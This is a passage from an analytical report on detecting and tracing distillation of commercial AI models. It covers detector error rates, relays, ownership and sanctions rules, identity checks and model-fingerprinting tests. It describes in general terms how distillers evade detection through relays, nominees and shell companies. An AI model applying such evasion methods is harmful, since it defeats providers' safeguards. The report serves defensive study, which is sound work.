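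The detector is much better than guessing. Before it runs, the odds that a given account is guilty are 1 to 999. A guilty account is 90 times as likely as an innocent one to trigger a flag (0.90 / 0.01), so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. Those odds justify investigating the account but are weak grounds for banning it.

A second signal with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 90 again, giving 8,100 to 999, so about 89 percent of the accounts with both flags would be guilty. But this holds only if the two signals' errors are independent. The errors of high throughput and immediate maximum use are not independent, because a company that has just switched from a competitor triggers both.

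A provider can also monitor the kinds of account where distillers are more common more closely, as banks do with high-risk customers. Anthropic says distillers most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and schemes for start-ups. Suppose these make up 50,000 of the million accounts and include half of the 1,000 guilty ones. The same detector would flag 450 guilty accounts and 495 innocent ones among them, so nearly half the flags would be right. However, students and small companies would face most of the extra scrutiny.

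These error rates matter for the agencies' recommendation that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the altered answers could have shallower reasoning or a different style, and the provider wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change could work around it. If a provider did this to all 10,890 accounts flagged among the million, 92 percent of the customers receiving altered answers would be innocent, and they wouldn't know to complain. A bank also keeps its suspicions secret from the customer, but filing a report doesn't alter the customer's payments.

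### What changes when a provider scores groups

Suppose the 1,000 guilty accounts belong to 20 pools of 50. The provider has also linked all the other accounts into 19,980 innocent groups of 50, such as colleagues at one firm. It uses the same detector but acts only when the detector flags at least five accounts in a group.

In a guilty pool the detector flags 45 accounts on average, so all 20 pools will almost certainly cross the threshold. In an innocent group it flags half an account on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is

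P(X ≥ 5) ≈ 0.00015

where X is the number of flagged accounts in an innocent group of 50. Multiplied by 19,980 groups, that gives about three innocent groups. The provider would act against 23 groups, of which 20, or 87 percent, would be guilty. Roughly 150 innocent accounts would suffer instead of 9,990.

The improvement depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful because people in a group often do the same work. If fifty engineers at one company run the same automated tests, the detector will tend to flag all of them or none. In the worst case, all the false flags fall on 1 percent of the innocent groups and hit every member. About 200 innocent groups would then cross the threshold along with the 20 guilty pools. Only 9 percent of the groups over the threshold would be guilty, which is hardly better than scoring accounts one at a time.

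Grouping accounts helps most when the evidence that links them differs from the evidence that makes them suspicious. An employer can explain why its staff share a payment card and send similar prompts, but the same pattern is harder to explain when the accounts are in the names of unconnected people.

### A relay hides its customers

The example assumed that every account in a pool used for distillation behaves like a distiller. But relays also carry requests from ordinary programmers and spread all the traffic across the same accounts. If this diluted the suspicious traffic so much that the detector had only a 5 percent chance of flagging each account, the chance of it flagging five or more of the 50 accounts in a pool would fall to about 10 percent. The provider would then find only about two of the 20 pools.

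The provider could still recognise a relay. Fifty accounts that share payment details and send prompts from many different writers around the clock are suspicious whatever the prompts contain. If the provider's terms forbid resale, it can ban the accounts without proving distillation. But a ban would also cut off the programmers who use the relay, and the provider still wouldn't know which of the relay's customers was training a model.

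Reading the prompts sometimes helps, because a distiller's repetitive requests may stand out even when mixed with other users' traffic. It doesn't help when an operator sells its logs later, because those requests were ordinary when the provider answered them.

Banks face a similar problem in correspondent banking. A small bank in Fiji that needs to make dollar payments may hold an account with a large bank in New York, which handles payments for the Fijian bank's customers without knowing them. International standards from the Financial Action Task Force require the New York bank to learn about the Fijian bank's business, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from senior management before opening the account. It doesn't have to investigate every customer of the Fijian bank. If those customers can use the New York account directly, however, the New York bank must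 also satisfy itself that the Fijian bank has checked them and can supply their details on request.

An AI company could apply a similar rule to intermediaries that operate openly, such as cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service. The three agencies say that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. The company could deal only with aggregators that check their customers and attach a stable code to each customer's requests. The code wouldn't have to reveal the customer's name, but it would let the company score each customer separately and ask the aggregator about a particular one, instead of having to judge the aggregator's traffic as a whole.

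The comparison doesn't hold for hidden relays. The New York bank knows that its customer is a bank, but the provider thinks it has fifty unrelated subscribers, so it can't assess the controls of the business behind them. Wire transfers also carry the names of payer and payee from bank to bank, while a request forwarded by a hidden relay carries no comparable information.

### What AI companies share

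A distiller who spreads requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini lets each provider see only part of the pattern. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to correlate what they see. SecureWorld points out that there is no established mechanism for this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would run one or what legal protection participants would need.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have shared ways of bypassing safeguards, among other things, and that the agreement also covers information about suspected attackers. Its examples do not include distillation, but in April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three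 companies were using the Forum to share information about it. Anthropic had already said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

The cooperation seems to be narrow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. The Forum's members also do not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or any start-ups.

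Meserole gave antitrust law as the reason. It restricts agreements between competitors, so if several AI companies agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott. Just Security argues that companies' lawyers can't easily tell researchers what is safe to discuss. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. An official opinion on a specific plan often takes months, far longer than a relay operator needs to replace a banned account.

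Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies have more room than this suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several existing routes already allow joint safety work, with differing degrees of protection. Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They were considering agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, which restrict competition far more directly than sharing suspicious network addresses does.

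Lawyers still have reason to be cautious, because guidance from regulators wouldn't stop private lawsuits. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September case that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The case makes any new contact between the same companies look riskier, even though it isn't about distillation.

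Cybersecurity offers a precedent. American regulators announced in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and the following year Congress passed a law that explicitly protects such sharing. That law doesn't clearly cover distillation, and it may lapse on 11 December 2026, the expiry date given in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

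A bill introduced in July 2026 would give similar protection to companies addressing AI security risks, including distillation by companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address those risks. Just Security favours the bill, which its contributors' organisation helped to shape. The bill would also protect agreements to delay new models, which may make it harder to pass. In September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A month later the administration dismissed the request for exemptions as a way to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A bill that protected only the sharing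 of evidence of distillation would avoid most of that dispute.

Legal protection from antitrust claims wouldn't settle what companies may reveal about their customers. Prompts can contain medical details, trade secrets or passwords, and payment records identify people. The Center for a New American Security suggests sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and two companies can compare hashes without showing each other the texts. With an ordinary hash, changing one letter produces a completely different code, so comparing hashes would catch a prompt sent unchanged to two providers but miss the variations that Anthropic describes. Other kinds of code give similar results for similar texts, but they reveal more about what the customer wrote.

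Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a distillation attack. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing these attacks. The institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Without a common definition, one company might report an account to the others as suspicious for something another company allows.

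## Finding who controls an account and who gains from a model

A provider that has linked fifty accounts to one operator still has to find out who the operator is and who the operator works for. Banks face the same problem when a customer is a company, and governments have written detailed rules for tracing a company to the people behind it. An AI provider can borrow much from those rules when its customer is a business. The rules are less useful for a relay's accounts, which are often in individuals' names, and they need major changes to apply to a model.

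### How the rules define an owner

FATF sets the international standards. Its Recommendation 24 covers companies, and Recommendation 25 covers trusts, in which one person manages property for the benefit of others. Both require countries to make sure their authorities can quickly get accurate, current information about beneficial owners. For companies, that means keeping a register or having an equally efficient alternative. Each country chooses how large a shareholding makes someone a beneficial owner, up to 25 percent.

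The European Union uses the maximum threshold. Under its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company's shares, votes or rights to profits is a beneficial owner. KG Legal, a Polish law firm, points out that the older threshold is "above 25%", so someone with exactly 25 percent of the shares does not meet it. The European Commission can set a lower threshold, normally 15 percent or less, for types of company with a high risk of money laundering.

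A person who controls a company by means other than shares is also a beneficial owner. If the founder of an AI laboratory keeps only 10 percent of the shares but can still appoint most of the board, the founder is a beneficial owner. Vetoes, family ties and private agreements can also give someone control. Under the EU regulation, a company must look for people with such control even if it has already found a large shareholder.

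A person can secretly control a company through a nominee, who appears as the shareholder or director but follows that person's instructions. EU law treats nominee arrangements as a possible means of control even when nothing is in writing.

American rules on ownership have a different purpose, which is to enforce sanctions. The US Treasury publishes a list of sanctioned people and companies, whose property Americans must freeze. A sanctioned person could otherwise easily get around the list by setting up a new company, so the Treasury treats any company as sanctioned if those on the list together own 50 percent or more of it.

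In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted an "affiliates rule" for export controls. It modelled the rule on the Treasury's, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The rule extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by companies on the department's restricted lists. It was in force for only six weeks before Washington suspended it as part of a trade agreement with China. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027.

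### One laboratory under four rules

Suppose a person, X, owns 60 percent of a holding company, H, and H owns 50 percent of an AI laboratory, L. The other shareholders raise no concern. Because the rules apply to different kinds of owner, assume also that X is on the relevant American lists, H has its headquarters in China, and L is in Singapore.

The basic EU method is to multiply the shares along the chain:

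60% × 50% = 30%

This is above 25 percent, so X is a beneficial owner of L. If X also held shares in L through another company, the two results would be added.

However, the regulation has a separate test for chains that combine control at one level with ownership at another, and it appears to apply here. X controls H, because 60 percent is more than half, and H owns more than 25 percent of L, so X is a beneficial owner of L without any multiplication. Both methods give the same answer here, but they would differ if H owned only 40 percent of L. Multiplication would then give 24 percent, below the threshold, while X would still qualify through control of H. Multiplication is also new to some countries, such as Germany, where Deloitte Legal notes that current practice does not permit it and tests for control at each level instead.

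OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, doesn't multiply ownership shares either. In its example, a sanctioned person owns 50 percent of one company, which owns 50 percent of another. The second company is sanctioned, although the person's share of it is only 25 percent. In the same way, H counts as sanctioned because X owns at least half of it, and L does because H owns at least half of L. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* explains that the calculation under the Commerce Department's rule also "resets" at each level, so L would face export restrictions if that rule were in force.

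Anthropic's September 2025 rule covers companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. H owns exactly 50 percent of L, so the percentage test doesn't cover L.

| Rule | Calculation | Result for L |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, from July 2027 | 60% × 50% = 30%; X also controls H | X is a beneficial owner |
| US Treasury | 60% and 50% are both at least 50% | Sanctioned, because X is |
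| US Commerce Department, suspended | Same as the Treasury's | Would face export restrictions |
| Anthropic | H's 50% is not more than 50% | Passes the percentage test |

One share can change these answers. If H bought one more share in L, L would fail Anthropic's percentage test. If H sold one instead, L would no longer be sanctioned under the Treasury's rule, but X would still be a beneficial owner under EU law. The EU can use a broad definition because being a beneficial owner is not an offence and only means that the person's name must go on record.

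L might still fail Anthropic's rule on other grounds. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes a wider prohibition on organisations whose ownership structures "subject them to control" from such places. If H could appoint most of L's directors, L would probably fall under that wording. But The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from Claude* describes the percentage test as applying to ownership by firms headquartered in unsupported regions. A Chinese citizen who owned a Singaporean company outright would not trigger that test, although a search for beneficial owners would identify them.

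Anthropic's use of the word "indirectly" also leaves unclear how to calculate ownership through an intermediate company. If a Chinese company owned 60 percent of a Singaporean holding company that owned 60 percent of a laboratory, the Treasury's method would treat the Chinese company as the laboratory's majority owner because both stakes are majorities. Multiplying the stakes would instead give it 36 percent.

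### Registers and nominees

These calculations are only as accurate as the shareholding data they use. Under the EU regulation, companies must report their beneficial owners to a central register, update the entry within 28 days of any change and check it at least once a year. The entry must describe any companies between the reporting company and its beneficial owners, and the share each one holds. But companies report this information themselves, and the people who most want to hide their ownership have the strongest reason to falsify it.

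When nobody checks a register, even obvious errors can stay in it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed Britain's register and found about 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under two years old, and five people listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. A computer can find errors like these easily, but an entry that names a plausible adult who is actually a nominee looks the same as a true one. This kind of analysis therefore can't establish what share of a register is accurate.

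Since November 2025, British law has required new directors and beneficial owners to prove their identity. This should stop people from registering toddlers in these roles, but it will do less about nominees, who can prove their own identities.

Other registers are harder to use. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to its register. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. The new EU regulation requires companies to disclose their owners to banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, but AI providers are not among those businesses. An AI provider can demand the information only as a condition of its contract.

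American sanctions cases show how nominees defeat a percentage test. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes several involving Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch whom the US sanctioned in 2018. GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, kept managing an investment for him. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing company was not sanctioned, because no sanctioned person owned half of it. The Treasury fined GVA Capital about $216 million in June 2025, on the grounds that its senior managers had dealt with Kerimov and his nephew personally and knew whose money it was.

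IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, had similar legal advice and had written assurances that the investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions. It paid $11.5 million to settle its case because its executives knew that the money came from Kerimov.

In March 2026 the Treasury issued guidance on such arrangements. Its warning signs include transfers to relatives or close associates, structures with no apparent business purpose, and evasive answers about a sanctioned person's role. These signs are useful, but the cases depended on what managers had learned from years of personal contact, which a model provider that sells subscriptions online usually doesn't have. The cases also don't show how often nominees succeed, since they include only schemes that the Treasury discovered.

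### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic introduced its rule because some groups were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI in China, as saying no major American AI company had previously imposed a formal public ban of this kind. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to comply with its policy on supported regions, so a customer with a prohibited owner breaches its contract wherever it operates.

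Cook thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenues in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic presumably already knew who many of the affected customers were, since it could make this estimate. The rule is easiest to enforce against a subsidiary that uses its parent's name and appears in its parent's accounts, and much harder to enforce against a shell company like the one Anthropic says MiniMax used for its relay.

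A provider could still learn something by asking business customers to name their beneficial owners and comparing the answers with company registers, payment details and actual use. It could start with the risk factors listed in the EU regulation, which include nominee shareholders, ownership structures that seem too complicated for the business, payments from unconnected third parties, and companies set up in places where they do no real business. Each has innocent explanations. For example, a start-up may have registered in Delaware or Singapore because its investors preferred it.

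False answers can be useful too. If a customer names an owner and the provider later finds that someone else pays the bills and gives the instructions, the provider has grounds to close the account without proving distillation.

### What an identity check establishes

The ownership rule applies to organisations. An individual subscriber has no shares to count, so the provider has to establish whether the person is real and whether they are acting for somebody else.

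Anthropic's identity checks address the question of who controls an account. According to Qian, Anthropic asks for a photo ID and selfie only in certain cases, such as when a particular use or a warning from its own systems triggers a check. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI platform with checks at this level, but reports using it from mainland China without triggering one.

Selective checks make sense when, as in the earlier example, more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent. If all of them were asked for identification, most innocent customers would lose only a few minutes, but some would refuse to hand over a passport scan or would lack suitable documents.

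Passing the check shows that a live person resembled the photograph on a document, but not who will write the prompts afterwards. If a relay's operator pays someone to open an account, that person is in effect a nominee, and the operator gives the instructions. The check would correctly verify the nominee. FATF's full definition of a beneficial owner covers this case because it includes the person on whose behalf a transaction takes place. To apply it, a provider would have to keep checking whether the person it verified is still using the account.

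Limits on how often one person can pass an identity check also help. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted access to some of its advanced models through its API, and allowed each identity document to verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person would need more than twelve years to verify fifty organisations, so an operator who wants to verify them all at once needs fifty people. That raises the cost, though perhaps not by much. Qian notes that people in Cambodia and Kenya had their irises scanned for another identity scheme, and that the scans sold for under $30 each. If each verified Claude account required a similar payment, 20,000 accounts would add less than $600,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

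The payments do leave more evidence. Every recruit is a potential witness, and one recruiter's records might connect hundreds of accounts.

### Customers of data centres and resellers

Model providers could check who is behind a distillation campaign, and so could companies that rent out chips. The developer of a student model needs chips to train it, and may rent them.

For years American export controls largely ignored rented computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services verify foreign customers' identities.

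The department went further in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of those countries.

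Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work between linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such a customer after receiving the chips.

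In the invented chain, this could expose the company behind S1 even though T's provider had seen only the relay. But the rule does not depend on where training data came from, so it would apply equally to a Chinese company that had never used an American model's outputs. It would also miss a distiller that owned its chips. A developer can fine-tune a small student model on purchased answers with far fewer than 760 H100s. The "ultimate parent" test is also hard to apply to a joint venture such as L, in which H owns exactly half.

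Resellers also make this difficult, because they deal with the customer in place of the AI company. The EU regulation lets a bank rely on another regulated business to identify a customer, under a written agreement. The other business must hand over copies of the identity documents within five working days of a request, and the bank remains responsible if the checks were inadequate. An AI company could put the same terms in its contracts with cloud platforms and authorised resellers. It would bear the consequences of a bad check, so it would have a reason to test the reseller's work occasionally.

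### Three meanings of "owner" for a model

A model's abilities can't be divided among their sources the way a company's shares are divided among its owners. S2 may have learned some programming from S1's answers, some from public code, and some from trying problems itself, with no way to say that T supplied 30 percent of the result.

The share of a model's fine-tuning text that traces back to T doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from T. If T's answers made up 60 percent of the text used to fine-tune S1, and S1's answers made up 50 percent of the text used for S2, a regulator could multiply the two and give T a 30 percent share of S2. But a thousand excellent solutions might teach a student more than a million routine ones. A teacher that only graded S1's attempts would have a share of zero, and so would the illicit teacher in the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, because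 its student trained on legitimate questions.

The Treasury's method works no better. If any model trained on the outputs of T's descendants were itself a descendant, the label would spread without limit. Chatbot text is widespread on the internet and in many public datasets, so nearly every new model, including those made by the teachers' competitors, would probably count as a descendant of several commercial teachers.

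"Owner" might refer to any of three parties, which are more useful to treat separately: whoever controls the model, whoever paid for its training data, and the teacher model whose abilities it carries.

A disclosure rule could most easily cover control. It could require a company to name itself and its beneficial owners if it decides how to change a model, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Authorities could check the answer against company registers, which have the weaknesses already described, and a cloud platform could confirm which customer runs the model. Disclosing control becomes harder once a developer has published the weights, because everyone who downloads them controls their own copy, but the rule could still require the name of the original publisher.

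A company can profit from a model without controlling it. The company that sells product P, for example, might pay S2's developer for access but have no say over S2. Its accounts would show what it earned from P, and its contract with the developer would show any revenue split. An auditor could verify both, but neither would show whether the company knew about T.

A rule could require developers to list their training-data suppliers and keep the contracts, invoices and datasets. An auditor could compare the list with the developer's bank payments and training records. Financial investigation is probably more useful here than anywhere else in the chain, because a sale leaves records with the buyer, the seller and their banks. SenseTime's alleged purchases of Claude transcripts from data vendors would be an obvious case to examine. But S1's developer knows only that it bought D from the data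 seller. To trace D from the seller back to the relay, an investigator would also need the seller's records. A developer that downloaded D for free would have no payment to trace.

The teacher is the hardest party to identify. A rule could require every developer to name the models whose outputs it knowingly used, including any that graded or filtered its data. These declarations could then be linked, as an ownership register links a company to its parent and the parent to its owner. S2's developer would name S1. S1's developer would have to name T, but might not know T was involved if the data seller never mentioned it. Even a seller that named T could be wrong if the relay had secretly substituted a cheaper model.

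The suspended affiliates rule offers one possible way to deal with honest ignorance. Kharon explains that under the rule, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer must find out how much. If the exporter can't, it must get a licence before exporting. Similarly, a developer that knew a dataset contained a model's answers could be required to find out which model wrote them or declare the source unknown. This would make it harder for developers to benefit from not asking. It would also burden academics and small companies that use public datasets, and a regulator might learn very little from a long list of "unknown" sources.

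An auditor can check a declaration about teachers against the developer's files, but that won't reveal a teacher missing from the files. T's provider could search its logs for the answers in D, but it would need to have kept the logs, be allowed to search them under its privacy commitments, and have a copy of D, which the developer of S1 has no reason to volunteer. Without the logs or D, the remaining evidence about T is in the behaviour of S1 and S2.

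## Fingerprints that link one model to another

Copying a model's weights leaves different evidence from copying its answers. Suppose a company downloads Qwen and fine-tunes it on medical questions. Fine-tuning starts from Qwen's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so the finished model's weights nearly match Qwen's. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, so even if it has Qwen's design and learns from the same data, its weights end up with almost no position-by-position resemblance to Qwen's.

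A student model trained on a teacher's answers never receives the teacher's weights. If S1's developer made it by fine-tuning Qwen on T's answers, comparing weights would link S1 to Qwen but not to T. An investigator would have to look for T's influence in what S1 writes.

Most fingerprinting research deals with methods for detecting copied weights, which can expose a developer who falsely claims to have trained a model from scratch. But in the hypothetical chain, every hop after T passes on outputs, so T's provider needs methods that work without shared weights, and fewer of those exist.

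### Comparing weights

Cisco has released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, for comparing models whose weights anyone can download. It first compares the models' published designs. Matching designs often prove little because, as Cisco points out, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use the same building blocks. When two models might merely share a design, the tool calculates five measures from their weights.

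Two of the measures use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. One compares how the tokens are arranged relative to each other, and the other compares how large their numbers are, which reflects how common each word was in the training data. The third measure compares the normalisation layers, small sets of weights that rescale signals passing through the model and change little during fine-tuning. The fourth compares how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last. The fifth compares a sample of weights position by position and should be near zero for models trained independently.

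The tool combines these measures into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a common origin. It ignores tokenizer similarity because developers often reuse tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. For example, StableLM and Pythia, two families of open models, share a tokenizer but no weights.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary for a specialised field. These appear to be related pairs that the tool missed. If so, it found about 93 percent of the related pairs and wrongly linked none of the unrelated ones. That is a good result, but 56 pairs are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A tool that wrongly linked 5 percent of unrelated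 pairs would still make no errors on 56 of them about 6 percent of the time.

### The accusation against Upstage

A public dispute in South Korea centred on normalisation layers. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that another Korean company, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme that required them to develop models from scratch. An evaluation that would eliminate one team was due to start four days after Ko's post.

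Ko's evidence was that some of the two models' normalisation weights, known as LayerNorm weights, had a KoreaTechDesk-reported "cosine similarity" of 96.8 percent. Cosine similarity treats each set of weights as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

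Cosine similarity is misleading when all the weights are positive and close to the same value, as LayerNorm weights tend to be. Take two invented sets of four weights, (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.04, or about 0.99. But each set has an average of 1, and subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The products of the matching entries add up to zero, so the two sets are uncorrelated, and the similarity of 0.99 came entirely from their shared average.

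Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded at a briefing the next day. He disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. He argued that LayerNorm weights would look similar in any two models, and compared the accusation to pointing out that two English dictionaries have similar contents. He also demanded an apology. Ko apologised on 3 January, explaining that he had thought the matter important enough to make public before checking further.

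Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then repeated the comparison with the averages removed, which gives the Pearson correlation. For comparison, it also included INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
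| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Microsoft's Phi looks at least as close to Solar as GLM does. If Ko had compared Solar with Phi before posting, he would have seen that a high score was not evidence of copying. Sionic AI also found that mismatched layers of Solar and GLM, such as the tenth and the thirtieth, had an average similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for matching layers. If Upstage had copied GLM, the matching layers should have been clearly more similar than the mismatched ones.

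Sionic AI still does not treat the low correlation as proof of independence, because LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 percent of a model of this size. The training logs and checkpoints are better evidence for Upstage, which could answer within a day because it had kept those records and was willing to show them. A company that treated its training methods as a trade secret would have had much more trouble refuting the accusation.

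### Agreement on the next token

Many models are available only as online services, so an investigator can't inspect their weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still answers much like the model it came from.

The investigator chooses a suspected parent and a set of control models, which do similar work but cannot be ancestors of the suspect. All of them receive the same short, random prompts. A prompt such as "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model would continue with "be". The investigator records only the first token of each answer and calculates

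μ = (prompts on which the suspect and the other model give the same token) / n

where n is the number of prompts. The investigator does this for the suspected parent and for each control. No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models agree to some extent too. What matters is whether the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more than with every control.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with its suspected parent on 45 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38 percent. If the true agreement rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.0007). With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give p ≈ 0.16, which is too weak to support a conclusion.

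Each of the ten comparisons, one per control, could produce a chance result, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction. They sort the ten p-values from smallest to largest and require the smallest to be at most 0.05 / 10, the next at most 0.05 / 9, and so on until the largest, which must be at most 0.05. They classify the suspect as a descendant only if all ten pass.

The test was run on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80 to 90 percent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were descendants. The second figure depends on the mix of models tested, just as the equivalent figure for accounts depends on the mix of accounts. In the larger of the two benchmarks, 383 of the 531 models were descendants.

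On the larger benchmark, the test found many more of the descendants with 2,000 prompts than with 500, but the share of its accusations that were correct fell from 95 percent to 92 percent. More prompts also let the test pick up slight similarities between models that are real but have nothing to do with descent.

The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on the larger benchmark, fewer than 10 percent of the accusations were correct. That benchmark includes specialised models, and two independent coding models will look suspiciously alike if all the controls are general chatbots.

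Even with well-chosen controls, the test can wrongly link two models that were trained separately on the same data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to two Pythia models, one trained on a large public dataset and the other, in a separate run, on the same dataset with duplicates removed. The two agreed on 79.8 percent of prompts. A fine-tune of the first model agreed with it on only 77.1 percent, and the unrelated controls on 49 to 65 percent. The test would have classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from the dataset itself, which probably raised the agreement, since the original test uses random prompts.

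### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for traces of training order, which shared data can't explain. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so two models trained on the same documents will usually get them in different orders. Models retain recent training text slightly better than earlier text, which leaves a faint record of the order in each model. Models fine-tuned from it inherit that record.

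To run the test, a developer takes passages from its own training data and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others for any model, so the developer compares the result with that of an independent reference model. The test statistic is the rank correlation between

log [p_suspect(x) / p_reference(x)] and t(x)

where x is a passage and t(x) is its position in the training order. A rank correlation measures whether passages that come later in the order also tend to score higher. If the suspect is independent of the developer's training run, shuffling guarantees that any correlation is due to chance, whatever the data contained. The p-value is therefore exact, which is not true of tests based on general resemblance.

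The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but become clear over enough passages. Of more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, all but six had a p-value of at most 0.00000001. Three of the fine-tunes that were hardest to link to their original models were also much worse than those models at predicting ordinary text, so they had lost some of their value.

The method also separates the two Pythia models that the agreement test confused. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the version trained on data without duplicates and got a p-value of 0.96 against the other version's training order and about 5 × 10⁻²³ against its own. They also found that another published Pythia model had apparently been trained on a different dataset from the one named in its documentation.

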